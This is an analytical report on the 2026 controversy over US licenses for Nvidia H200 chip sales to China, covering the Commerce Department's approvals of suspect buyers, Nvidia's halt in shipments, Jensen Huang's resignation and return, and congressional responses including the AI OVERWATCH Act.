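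Other critics asked whether Lutnick's friendship with Jensen Huang had weakened oversight. Before joining the government, Lutnick ran the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, which held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock when he was nominated, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. Banks can hold shares for trading or for clients, so that figure does not measure Lutnick's own stake in Nvidia. The friendship and the shares are reasons to examine Lutnick's decisions, but neither is evidence that he influenced a particular license.

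By December 1, no charges in the Megaspeed case had become public.

### Bessent's criticism of Commerce

The disagreement inside the administration became public on November 13, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Commerce on CNBC. He said the Treasury, the Defense Department, the State Department and the Office of the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months". "But Commerce has the pen, Commerce BIS has the pen," he added (Mollman, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*, 2026). Bessent also said his deputy had been pushing for the listing for months. Megaspeed was not on the list as of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

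Formally, Commerce cannot block a listing by itself, because the Entity List committee decides by majority. If Treasury took part, the departments Bessent named would have had three of the five votes. The Trade Representative has no seat. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, which is presumably what Bessent meant by "the pen". He did not claim that the committee had voted, so Commerce may never have brought the case to a vote, or the other departments may never have forced one.

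A listing could also have complicated the criminal investigation by warning the company and its partners. That might be a good reason for delay, although Megaspeed already knew about the government's interest because BIS agents had interviewed its chief executive in June 2025.

Bessent presented the delay as a failure to carry out the president's wishes. Catalini and Rugaber reported that he told CNBC he was frustrated because Trump had clearly ruled out sending China any Nvidia chips "above H100s". The remark is odd because the H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, and Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China. Taken literally, Bessent's version of the policy would have ruled out every H200 approval that BIS had granted. He may have meant the whole Hopper generation, which includes both chips, or he may have misspoken. Either way, he was complaining about Megaspeed, so the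 remark is poor evidence that he objected to the H200 program.

The Times had reported the day before that Lutnick resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Bessent would not discuss officials' private conversations. "We don't repeat conversations in the Situation Room," he said, according to The Irish Times' *Bessent points finger at Lutnick as Nvidia row ignites Washington blame game* (2026). The public therefore had one cabinet member's account of the delay and a newspaper's account of Lutnick's resistance, but no document showing what Trump had ordered or when.

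Reuters, citing two people familiar with the situation, reported on November 12 that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. Members of Congress were also sending him letters that week. But on November 16 the Justice Department publicly backed him, at least on the Megaspeed investigation, in a joint statement with Commerce that credited the investigation to "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce under Secretary Howard Lutnick".

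Bessent's criticism does not fully apply to New Matrix and Maginfra. Commerce also leads on H200 licenses, but other departments review the applications and can object. If BIS followed the usual procedure, officials outside Commerce could also have asked who owned New Matrix and where it would build its servers. A full explanation of the approval would need to cover what those departments saw and whether any raised concerns.

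### Trump's remarks

Trump's first public comments on the affair were about Jensen Huang. "I haven't heard he's done anything wrong," Trump said on November 9, according to Stanciuc. The same day, he said the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving Huang. In another remark that week, quoted by the AP, Trump defended Huang by repeating Huang's assurance that he had "absolutely no idea that the person in question was a spy". These remarks were about what Huang knew of one woman, so they do not show whether Trump was satisfied with how BIS vetted Chinese buyers.

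According to Sputnik's *英伟达临时CEO：英伟达不再向中国供应H200人工智能芯片* (2026), Trump went further after Bessent's interview. He reportedly rejected the conclusion that weak export controls at Commerce might have harmed national security, and said that Nvidia was not supplying China with its most advanced chips. This is less well supported than Bessent's criticism, which the AP covered in detail. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, and it paraphrased Trump in two sentences without quoting him or giving the occasion. The position is at least consistent with his decision to allow H200 sales.

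The point about advanced chips is accurate but is an incomplete defense of the licensed sales. Although the H200 is not Nvidia's most advanced chip, the November 7 report was about who had permission to get it. The 28 Blackwell chips found at the companies linked to Alice Huang also suggest that a ban on selling those chips to China does not keep them all out.

Within about a week, Bessent also said he was satisfied. After returning from a trip to Asia with Trump, he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). By then, BIS had issued a rule on overseas data centers, which Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the first policy response to the scandal. The rule addressed Chinese companies' use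 of chips through firms like Megaspeed, but it did not explain why BIS had approved a server assembler whose listed address was an unfinished room in Beijing.

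## How did Nvidia respond?

Nvidia first replied to the November 7 report through a spokesman, John Rizzo, who said it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology and that Beijing itself was limiting imports of the H200. Neither point explains how New Matrix got through the checks. Ten days later, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips to China, but gave no reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had by then resigned in the scandal that also involved Megaspeed, so it is hard to tell how much the report influenced the decision.

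### Would China's military want the chips?

Rizzo's claim about the military is based on incentives, and it has some merit. A military that relies on American chips could lose its supply in a crisis, and it might worry that the chips contain hidden ways to monitor them or shut them down. Beijing has been trying to reduce China's dependence on foreign chips for similar reasons. A Chinese general free to choose between an H200 and an equally good Huawei chip would probably choose the Huawei chip.

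The choice is harder if the Chinese chip is slower or in short supply. An H200 also keeps working after the United States changes its export policy, so a military laboratory could use American chips now and switch later. The military wouldn't need to keep the chips to benefit from them, because a model trained on H200s can run on other hardware. The risk of depending on a rival is therefore a good reason not to build a permanent system around Nvidia, but a weaker reason to turn down the chips.

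In an NPR interview, Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, explained why advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*). His view is relevant to whether the chips would be useful to China's military, but it is not evidence that the military has bought any.

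What Chinese institutions try to buy is a better test. Some of the universities that sought or obtained servers from Maginfra and Inspur were involved in defense research, which counts against the idea that defense researchers would avoid such hardware on principle. But these universities also do a great deal of civilian research, and a server could be for either. A request for bids also shows only that a buyer wanted a product, and a signed contract shows only that someone agreed to supply it. Confirming that it arrived takes a delivery record or an inspection.

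Proof that the People's Liberation Army was using Nvidia chips would refute Rizzo's argument about what the military wants and make careful vetting more important, but it would not show that the companies approved to handle H200s had supplied the chips. Few licensed H200s reached China before August 2026, and smugglers had been bringing in other Nvidia chips for years, so investigators would still have to trace the chips to a particular seller.

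Huang was more cautious than Rizzo when House members questioned him under oath on December 1. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips. He also said repeatedly that he was not familiar with the military uses of his company's technology and would defer to the US government on them. The committee's Republican majority wrote the summary to criticize him, under a heading calling him unqualified to make national security judgments. Still, if Nvidia's chief executive does not know how militaries use its chips, the company is in a poor position to assure the public that China's military has no use for them.

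Rizzo's other point, about Beijing's import limits, was correct. The limits reduce the number of H200s that enter China, but they don't determine whether the companies that receive the chips are honest about their customers.

### Huang's resignation and return

AsiaOne reported that Huang stepped down on November 12 while facing allegations of affairs with an alleged Chinese spy and two Nvidia employees. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Nvidia's board formed a committee of independent directors, which hired its own lawyers, to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang.

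Huang has since admitted that he was unfaithful to his wife. In written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, was a spy, and that he had never given her confidential information. The two are not related.

Huang was absent for eleven days. He offered to return, but the board turned him down. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). On November 22, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. The board voted unanimously to do so the next day.

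Nvidia said the board was satisfied with Huang's candor and, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," as quoted in Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was not CEO, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure the board, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

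The administration therefore helped to restore Huang, who had lobbied it for months to allow H200 sales, while one of its departments was deciding on Nvidia's license applications. That is a reason to examine how independent the licensing decisions are, but it does not show that Huang's return affected any of them. BIS had approved New Matrix and Maginfra before the scandal broke.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia was investigating those two approvals. When Trump welcomed Huang's return, he urged Nvidia to continue its "thorough internal investigation of the Company's compliance with U.S. export controls", according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Nvidia described the directors' investigation more narrowly, as a response to the reports about Huang and foreign intelligence. The company may have been running a second inquiry, or Trump may have been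 describing the first one loosely. An inquiry into whether a spy had targeted Huang would not necessarily examine who owned New Matrix.

### The halt in shipments

Kress announced the halt on November 17, during Nvidia's quarterly earnings call. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-center products, such as the H200, to China in the quarter that ended October 25, and that it was "no longer shipping" them. She did not say when shipments had stopped or whether they might resume.

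Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, for the following quarter, with none from data-center computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The halt cost Nvidia very little. Licensed sales to China made up about 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The forecast's margin of error was $3.9 billion, considerably more than all the licensed China sales of the previous quarter. But those sales had been growing quickly. AiSeek noted that H200 shipments to customers based in China had brought in less than 1 percent of data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July.

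Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters came to less than $3.4 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Even if those chips accounted for all the sales, they would have sold for under $6,000 each, and an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

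The halt Kress announced was Nvidia's own decision and did not change the law. The January rule still allowed BIS to approve H200 sales, and Nvidia could resume shipping if its licenses were still valid. Some outlets made the halt sound more final than it was. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) described it as closing off a contested loophole in the US ban on selling advanced chips to China.

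Nvidia did not announce a resumption when it reinstated Huang on November 23, and Huang did not mention one in his written testimony on December 3.

### Why did Nvidia stop?

Beijing's import limits are the best-supported explanation. They were in place before November, affected every Chinese customer, and had already left a large stock of chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia would have had little reason to send more H200s, and owe the 25 percent tariff on each, while Chinese authorities were refusing to let in the ones that had already arrived. The limits would also explain why Nvidia removed China from its forecast, since it could not know when Beijing would relent.

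Kress did not blame Beijing's limits, which counts slightly against this explanation. Blaming them would have been easy, and Rizzo had pointed to them earlier in the month. Kress may have stayed silent because she did not want to antagonize Chinese officials, or because the limits were only part of the reason.

The Huang scandal could have made Nvidia more cautious. Huang was the company's main advocate of selling to China, and Kress announced the halt five days after he left. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* linked the announcement to closer scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales after the revelations about Huang. Jones, the board's chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark suggests the board was considering the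 politics of selling to China, but not that politics caused the halt.

Huang's return provides a partial test of this explanation. If the halt had depended mainly on his absence, he could have reversed it after November 23. In early December he was still defending licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He also told House members that selling China the more advanced Blackwell chips would be good for America, according to the index of his testimony in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Shipments did not quickly resume, which fits better with an obstacle outside the company. But Huang was also facing hostile questions in Congress, and restarting sales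 to China that week would have been reckless even without any other obstacle.

New US rules are a less convincing reason. On November 16, the day before the earnings call, the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centers abroad, as Wright reported in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (2026). The rules targeted that route rather than licensed exports to China. Nvidia might still have expected Washington to restrict licensed sales next, particularly after Bessent's remark about chips "above H100s". But a company that expects to lose its licenses could also ship as much as possible while they last.

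The main evidence that the November 7 report played a part in the halt is that it came out ten days before Kress spoke. If Nvidia had been worried only about New Matrix and Maginfra, it could have suspended sales to those two and kept supplying companies such as Tencent and ByteDance, whose identities nobody doubted. A complete halt would make more sense if the report had led Nvidia to recheck all its Chinese customers, but Kress did not mention such a review.

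Knowing when shipments stopped would help explain why they stopped. If the last licensed H200s shipped in October, neither the report nor Huang's resignation could have caused the halt, although both could have made Nvidia less willing to resume shipments. If shipments continued until the second week of November, Beijing's limits alone would be a weaker explanation, because they had been in force for months without stopping them.

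### What Nvidia said about vetting buyers

Nvidia's fullest public description of how it checks its customers is a short passage in Huang's Senate testimony. He wrote that a global team evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and identifies red flags. He did not say whether the team visits customers' premises, looks up their owners in Chinese corporate records, or asks server assemblers who will receive the finished machines. Any of these checks might have raised questions about New Matrix before the Times did. He did not name New Matrix or Maginfra.

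He was more specific about diversion, writing that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting chips to China or would do so. This assurance depends on what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if the company's checks were poor. It also doesn't address who would get the chips inside China, which is the concern about New Matrix and Maginfra.

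Huang said Nvidia had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. A tool that could locate chips might also help check on licensed H200s, if it showed that servers meant for one customer were running at another's site. Huang did not say whether Nvidia would require Chinese buyers to use Fleet Intelligence. Knowing a server's location would not be enough to identify who was using it over a network.

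Mollman and Feldman reported that Huang acknowledged at the hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now argues that no company can stop smuggling alone. That is reasonable when a buyer lies and resells the chips through several countries, but it is a weaker excuse for failing to notice a problem at an address that reporters could visit.

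Nvidia also reorganized its oversight of exports. The board set up a committee of independent directors to supervise trade compliance and national security risks. Technopolis News reported that Nvidia unveiled the committee on the day of the earnings call. The committee was hiring lawyers with national security experience, who would bring in their own expert advisers. Nvidia created the positions of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and Huang said the chief security officer would report directly to him.

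These changes could improve vetting, but Nvidia has not explained how they would affect its handling of license applications. The company was only beginning its search for a chief compliance officer on November 23, and Huang did not name anyone on December 3. The new officer will report to the board's nominating and governance committee, which should give the job some independence from the sales staff and Huang. A rule requiring someone to inspect a buyer's site before Nvidia applies for a license would be a practical change, but Nvidia has not announced one.

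Until now, Tim Teter, the general counsel, has been responsible for customer checks, according to Huang's testimony to the House. Teter said he had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). That complaint arose from the Megaspeed affair, but the head of compliance needs to trust what the chief executive tells him about any customer.

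Huang's general position is that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) reported that Huang said he would sell chips even to a company involved in a genocide if the sale were legal. That wording is the committee's, and its chairman is one of Huang's strongest critics. Huang also agreed in the interview that advanced chip sales need strong licensing rules.

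Under the January rule, much of the evidence about a buyer comes from the buyer, through Nvidia. Deferring to the government would be a sound policy if the government investigated each buyer independently. But if Nvidia treats a license as proof that a customer is acceptable, while BIS relies mainly on Nvidia's paperwork to grant it, a company's false story may go unchecked.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in getting its customers approved. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* reports that, after Teter's interview, the chairmen of the two House committees said Nvidia had helped Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for H200s. Some such contact is unavoidable, because the exporter has to describe the recipient's security arrangements to BIS. But Nvidia was also responsible for checking whether customers could be trusted, which is different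 from helping them win easier conditions.

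## What did members of Congress demand?

Members of Congress asked for records, testimony and new laws, but few of their demands concerned the companies in the November 7 report. The clearest exception was a November 12 letter from two Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, who cited the report and told the Commerce Department to preserve its files on Nvidia's licenses. Most other members, in both parties, asked about Megaspeed and Jensen Huang. The bills that could change how BIS vets Chinese buyers predated the scandal, although one important senator endorsed them only after it broke.

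### The Wyden and Neal letter

Wyden and Neal are the senior Democrats on Senate Finance and House Ways and Means, the committees that write tax and tariff law. In their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee, they announced an investigation into a "scheme to approve and tax exports" of Nvidia's chips. They wrote that Commerce had approved sales to Chinese "cutout" companies "with no physical presence at their listed addresses", and that there appeared to be "a profound lack of due diligence" in how it approved buyers.

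In espionage, a cutout is a go-between who hides the connection between two other parties, much like a front. Two analysts had told the Times that New Matrix may be one, but Wyden and Neal stated it as fact. They also referred to sales, although New Matrix and Maginfra had permission to assemble servers. Their complaint about due diligence doesn't depend on either point, because a reviewer could have discovered the empty offices without knowing who was behind the companies.

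Wyden and Neal told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to preserve records on the investigation that led to the 25 percent tariff, the department's handling of Nvidia's license applications, and its communications with or about Nvidia and Huang. The license files should show what BIS knew about New Matrix's premises, owners and customers. But the lawmakers did not ask Lutnick to hand over any files, and they set no deadline for a reply.

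They also suggested a political motive for the H200 decision, writing that Trump had allowed the sales only after Huang and Nvidia directed at least $26 million toward his personal priorities, such as the White House ballroom. The timing makes it reasonable to ask about influence, but it does not show that the money affected the decision, let alone the approval of any particular buyer.

### Is the tariff an export tax?

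Much of the letter is about the tariff, over which the two members' committees have the most authority. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied this clause strictly. It barred the government from collecting a general tax on premiums for insuring goods being exported in *United States v. IBM* (1996), and a harbor charge on exporters' cargo in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998).

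Wyden and Neal argue that the H200 tariff is an export tax collected when the chips enter the United States. The January rule routes the chips through the country, and the tariff's exemptions mean it falls mainly on chips bound for China. Trump also announced the 25 percent share two weeks before the date on which, according to the letter, Commerce allegedly sent him its findings on semiconductor imports.

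The administration's formal case is simpler, that Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232, which covers imports, and the importer owes it because the chip enters the country. Commerce had opened its investigation of semiconductor imports in April 2025, well before the H200 deal. Government lawyers could add that refunds on re-exported goods, which the proclamation rules out, are a benefit that Congress grants, and that the export clause is hard to apply to a Taiwanese chip that is only briefly in an American laboratory.

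The critics' account of the tariff's purpose is more convincing. Whether it would prevail in court depends on how far judges would look past the tariff's form as an import duty. A challenge may be slow to come because Nvidia, the obvious company to bring one, wanted the sales that the tariff accompanied.

In an argument that does not depend on the export clause, Wyden and Neal wrote that Congress created Section 232 to stop dangerous imports, and that Trump had used it as part of a plan to send sensitive chips to a rival. But even if a court threw out the tariff, the January rule on licenses would remain, and BIS could approve the same companies on the same paperwork.

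### The letters from Warren and Coons and from Cantwell

A day before Wyden and Neal wrote, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons, also Democrats, sent broader demands to Commerce, the State Department and the White House. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they asked all three to preserve records on exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, confirm in writing by November 17 that they had issued orders to do so, and brief members of Congress on the risks of the suspected spying operation.

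Warren and Coons focused on Megaspeed and Alice Huang. They asked for the intelligence memo that reportedly went to senior officials before Trump's trip to China in May, records of Huang's conversations with Trump, and correspondence about the Megaspeed inquiry. Their demand to preserve records covers the approved H200 buyers in general terms, by including "licensing decisions" on advanced chips. That should cover New Matrix's file as fully as the Wyden and Neal letter does. It is unclear whether the three offices met the deadline.

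Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick on November 16, asking him to use his department's powers to stop advanced chips from reaching companies with ties to China. According to the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she alleged that Commerce had let Chinese companies train AI models on American chips in overseas data centers, resisted other departments' requests to restrict Megaspeed, and suspended its investigation of that company. She also accused Commerce of creating a "loophole" that weakened earlier standards. She may have meant the January rule, in which case this is the part of her letter most closely related to the November 7 report.

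Commerce soon acted on two of Cantwell's complaints, though not necessarily because of her. It announced a rule on overseas data centers the day she published her letter and added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, as Mollman reported in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (2026). Neither step affected a company like New Matrix, which was inside China and had a license.

Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, followed with a letter on November 19 asking Lutnick whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about the Megaspeed investigation, and whether anyone at Commerce had objected to the role of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Mollman wrote that a Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorized Nvidia to contact the investigators beforehand. This answers part of the Times's account, but the official was not named.

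### What a letter can compel

Democrats were in the minority in both chambers when they wrote these letters, so they could not issue subpoenas, and a cabinet secretary could ignore their questions without legal penalty. Wyden and Neal reminded Lutnick that destroying records to obstruct a congressional investigation can bring up to five years in prison. That law protects inquiries by a chamber of Congress or one of its committees, and an inquiry by two minority members probably does not qualify. Still, an official who destroyed a file after receiving the letter would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

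Export licensing is a partial exception to the minority's weakness. The Export Control Reform Act keeps license applications confidential from the public, but it requires Commerce to show them to a committee with jurisdiction when the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. Warren was the senior minority member of Senate Banking, which oversees export controls, so she had a stronger legal claim to New Matrix's application than Wyden or Neal, whose committees deal with taxes. But the act provides no quick way to make the department comply if it stalls.

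Committee chairs have more power because they schedule hearings and can issue subpoenas, alone or with their committee's agreement depending on its rules. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of Senate Banking, told Huang that the committee would use "all tools at our disposal, including subpoenas" if he did not come voluntarily, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*. Huang testified on the date Scott had proposed. Scott had asked Lutnick to testify on December 10, but his hearing is now due on December 17. Senators have voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skips it, according to a headline that ran beside Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

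If an official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The president can also claim executive privilege, and a lawsuit over the claim can outlast the investigation.

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, so the members whose letters asked Commerce to preserve its files could soon be able to demand them. Wyden and Warren signed a December 2 letter to Huang as "incoming Chairs" of Finance and Banking (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Warren's committee will matter more for H200 licenses. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to lead the subcommittee that funds Commerce, said he was prepared to withhold money from the department. Enforcing that threat would not require a court, although Trump would still have to sign the spending bill.

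The December letter also suggests that the Democrats' attention was moving further from the approved buyers. Wyden and Warren asked how Nvidia came to export chips to companies with links to China's military and to sanctioned firms, but most of their questions were about taxes and accounting in Singapore. Nvidia had reported more than $23 billion in revenue billed there in one fiscal year, then changed its reporting method and stopped listing Singapore separately. The Singapore records could help explain Megaspeed, but they would contain little information about a server assembler in Beijing.

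### Republican reactions

Republicans, who could schedule hearings, were often as critical as Democrats. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, supported an investigation of Huang's possible influence on chip policy, as Mollenkamp reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said members needed to understand "possible chip diversion" and whether Chinese intelligence had influenced Huang's views. He said Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion".

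Moolenaar threatened to subpoena Huang if he would not agree to a date. Moolenaar, House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast and House Intelligence chairman Rick Crawford then asked to interview Huang on December 1 and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2. Both men appeared. Mast separately asked Kessler to testify on December 3. This request was potentially the most useful for understanding the H200 approvals, because Kessler's bureau had granted them. Mollman reported on December 8 that Mast still had questions for Kessler.

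Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said on December 6 that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. More than a year earlier, in a letter dated October 13, 2025, he had asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed, including any suspicious ownership (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). His reasons included near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and a chip supply route through an Inspur subsidiary.

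Cotton's letter concerned another company, but it is relevant to the November 7 report because it described empty premises and links to Inspur as warning signs months before BIS could have approved any H200 buyer under the January rule. BIS then approved Maginfra, which reportedly had both, although someone at Commerce had reason to know that an address was worth checking.

Checking the Entity List would not have been enough. An exporter's certification that no party is on the list depends on how recently the government has looked for companies to add. Commerce had not added any since October 2025, according to CBS News reporting relayed by the Milwaukee Sun in November.

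Most of the Republican criticism was still about Huang and Megaspeed, but Mast's committee also published license records on November 19, which are directly relevant to the approved buyers. None of the congressional leaders Mollenkamp quoted defended the H200 sales. The public defense came mainly from Nvidia and the administration. A White House official told Newsweek that Trump "maintains complete confidence" in Lutnick.

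Some Republicans had nevertheless accepted the January rule while opposing sales of better chips. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, one of Nvidia's harshest questioners in December, had promoted his chip bill in July as a way to write Trump's H200 policy into law.

### The chip provisions in the defense bill

That bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is the main proposal that would change how the government approves Chinese buyers. Banks introduced it on April 30 with two other Republicans, including Cotton, and three Democrats, including Warren. Mast sponsored a House version. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

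The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it, would require BIS to send two committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, a copy of each application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would have to include:

- the quantity of chips and the license conditions;
- the "ultimate consignee or end-user";
- a certification that there are enforceable ways to ensure that the recipient has not supported and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
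- a certification that the US government has no information suggesting such support;
- the analysis behind its conclusions.

The April text would also cancel every existing license for these chips, so all of the roughly two dozen approved companies would need new approval. BIS would have to deny new licenses until two weeks after Commerce gave Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI.

For a company like New Matrix, the 30-day notice would probably be the most useful part. With it, congressional staff could have looked up the address and the owners before BIS approved the license, as reporters did afterward. But because the text requires BIS to name the consignee "or" the end user, BIS might name only the assembler and not the customer who would get the servers. An agency can also truthfully certify that it has no information about military ties if it hasn't looked for any, though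 the requirement to supply its analysis would make it harder to hide that it hadn't looked.

The version that Senator Jim Banks got into the Senate's defense bill in July seems milder. His office's summary, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes an 18-month ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. For less advanced chips, which would include the H200, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not hurt American supply, break existing rules on end users or give unauthorized parties remote access. The summary does not mention canceling licenses. These conditions resemble those in the January rule, but BIS itself would have to certify that they were met, whereas the rule lets it rely on the exporter's certifications.

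The versions differ in how much say they would give Congress. Under Mast's bill, Congress could block an export within 30 days by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way, because the president can veto the resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The committees would gain information and time to object in public, but would rarely make the final decision.

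In August 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would block any chip shipment to China unless Congress passed a resolution approving it, according to Congress.wiki's summary. This would give Congress real control, but it would be close to a ban because Congress would have to pass a new law for each shipment.

Supporters attached two other bills to the defense package. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. These measures could show whether servers licensed for one site had moved to another, but not who owned the buyer. Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require companies renting out computing power outside the United States to use its tracking software, Faisal reported. The MATCH Act restricts chipmaking machines and does not apply to H200 buyers.

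All three bills were already moving through Congress before November. House Foreign Affairs had advanced versions of each with support from both parties, and a July news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) said the three were going into the Senate's defense bill. The scandal may have removed the last obstacle. Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, backed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He did so shortly before opening the hearing with Huang.

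Nvidia's position had also changed, at least in public. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier Banks bill from the defense package. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote on December 4 that the package would include the 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips and a 30-day window for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips. House members released the defense bill's text on December 8, and RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reported the next day that it would tighten restrictions on chip exports to China. A review window for future licenses would not by itself undo the approvals BIS had already given to New Matrix and Maginfra, so the final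 law would also need something like the April bill's clause canceling existing licenses to do that.

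## What did the license records released on November 19 show?

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published Commerce Department records of AI chip licenses for China. They showed that by early May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number requested. Nvidia had named New Matrix and Maginfra on several of its applications. Coverage of the records does not include the number of chips for either company or BIS's decisions on the applications that named them.

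### How Mast could publish confidential records

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Commerce Department about the H200 in December 2025, using their right under the Export Control Reform Act to see confidential license files. Meeks's office said they were entitled to see applications, approvals, license conditions and the evidence behind each decision. By March 2026 they had received information on the first approval, according to a statement from the committee's Democrats.

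To publish such information, the full committee must also determine that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. Members voted on November 19 to make the documents public, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), credits Mast with exercising "his authorities", but under the act a chairman alone cannot release confidential applications.

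The release included BIS's tables of licensing decisions and the committee's summary highlighting particular applications. The tables are dated May 11, so they leave out any license BIS granted in the six months before the release.

It is unclear when the committee received the records. If it had the applications in May, its staff could have looked into New Matrix and Maginfra long before the Times published its findings. This matters for Mast's chip bill, which would give Congress 30 days to object to a license, because the extra time would help only if someone used it to check the buyers' names.

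### Chips requested and approved

Companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to J News Network's automated article *House panel releases records* (2026). The approvals covered two models, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

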